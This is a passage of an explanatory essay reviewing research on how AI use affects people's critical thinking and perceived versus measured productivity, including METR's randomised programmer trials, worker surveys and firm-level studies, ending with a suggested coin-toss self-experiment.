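Surveys are cheaper than such trials and can cover far more kinds of work. In a survey published in 2025, Lee and colleagues collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 knowledge workers. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. Participants also said their thinking had shifted from gathering information and producing work to checking the AI's answers, fitting them into the task and overseeing the result.

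This survey recorded what people said about their thinking at one time and did not test it, so it can't show that AI makes people think less, as many commentators claimed. Less effort may also be appropriate. Someone who has learned that an AI formats references perfectly has little reason to think hard about them. To find out whether people were putting in less effort only where the AI was reliable, the researchers would have needed to know how often it was wrong.

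The wording of a questionnaire can reverse the ranking of users. Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, surveyed 382 students at an American university. About a third were "strategic users", who used AI deliberately and evaluated its output. This group scored lowest on writing outcomes. However, the questions asked what students achieved by using AI, so a student who wrote a good essay mostly alone would get a low score. Hossain therefore concludes that such measures reward dependence on AI. Essay marks would be a better test, and would also show whether the strategic users wrote as well as Hossain supposes.

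### Perceived and measured gains

People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers work on their own open-source projects and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

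The slowdown is an outdated guide to what AI can do. METR (2026) ran a second experiment starting in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones.

| Programmers | Time taken with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second experiment, returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second experiment, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

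METR considers the newer figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. A drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged people too.

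So the trial no longer supports the claim that AI slows experienced programmers down. The programmers' error of about 40 percentage points still matters, because they were judging their own work, in their own field, immediately after doing it. The second experiment gives no evidence that people have become better at judging how AI affects their speed.

METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers. The typical respondent thought AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can rise more than value because people may use AI for work that matters little, such as a researcher building a dashboard in an hour that would once have taken a week but hardly helps the project. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The researchers also examined the seven people who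 claimed the most extreme gains, at least tenfold on two or more questions. They found public work from two of these people and concluded that both had overstated the increase in value.

A worker who saves time with AI may also overlook the time that others lose. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of 300 million work events at 718 firms. AI assistants and agents made programmers more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over to the firms' output. With agents, code reviews took longer, more code needed revision and reviewers made more comments. A programmer who judged the agent by how quickly she finished her own part would miss the extra work for reviewers. Similarly, the treasurer might save an afternoon writing the report, while the members spend several extra evenings making sense of it.

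Researchers can work around people's reluctance to give up AI by comparing AI systems with one another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures the benefit of a better model, but can't show how participants would have done without AI.

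People who want to know how much AI helps them could run a small version of the first trial. Before each of several dozen similar tasks, they would write down how long they expected it to take, then toss a coin to decide whether to use AI. They would also need to count any time they later spent correcting the work. METR's second experiment suggests that the hardest part would be sticking to the result of the coin toss.
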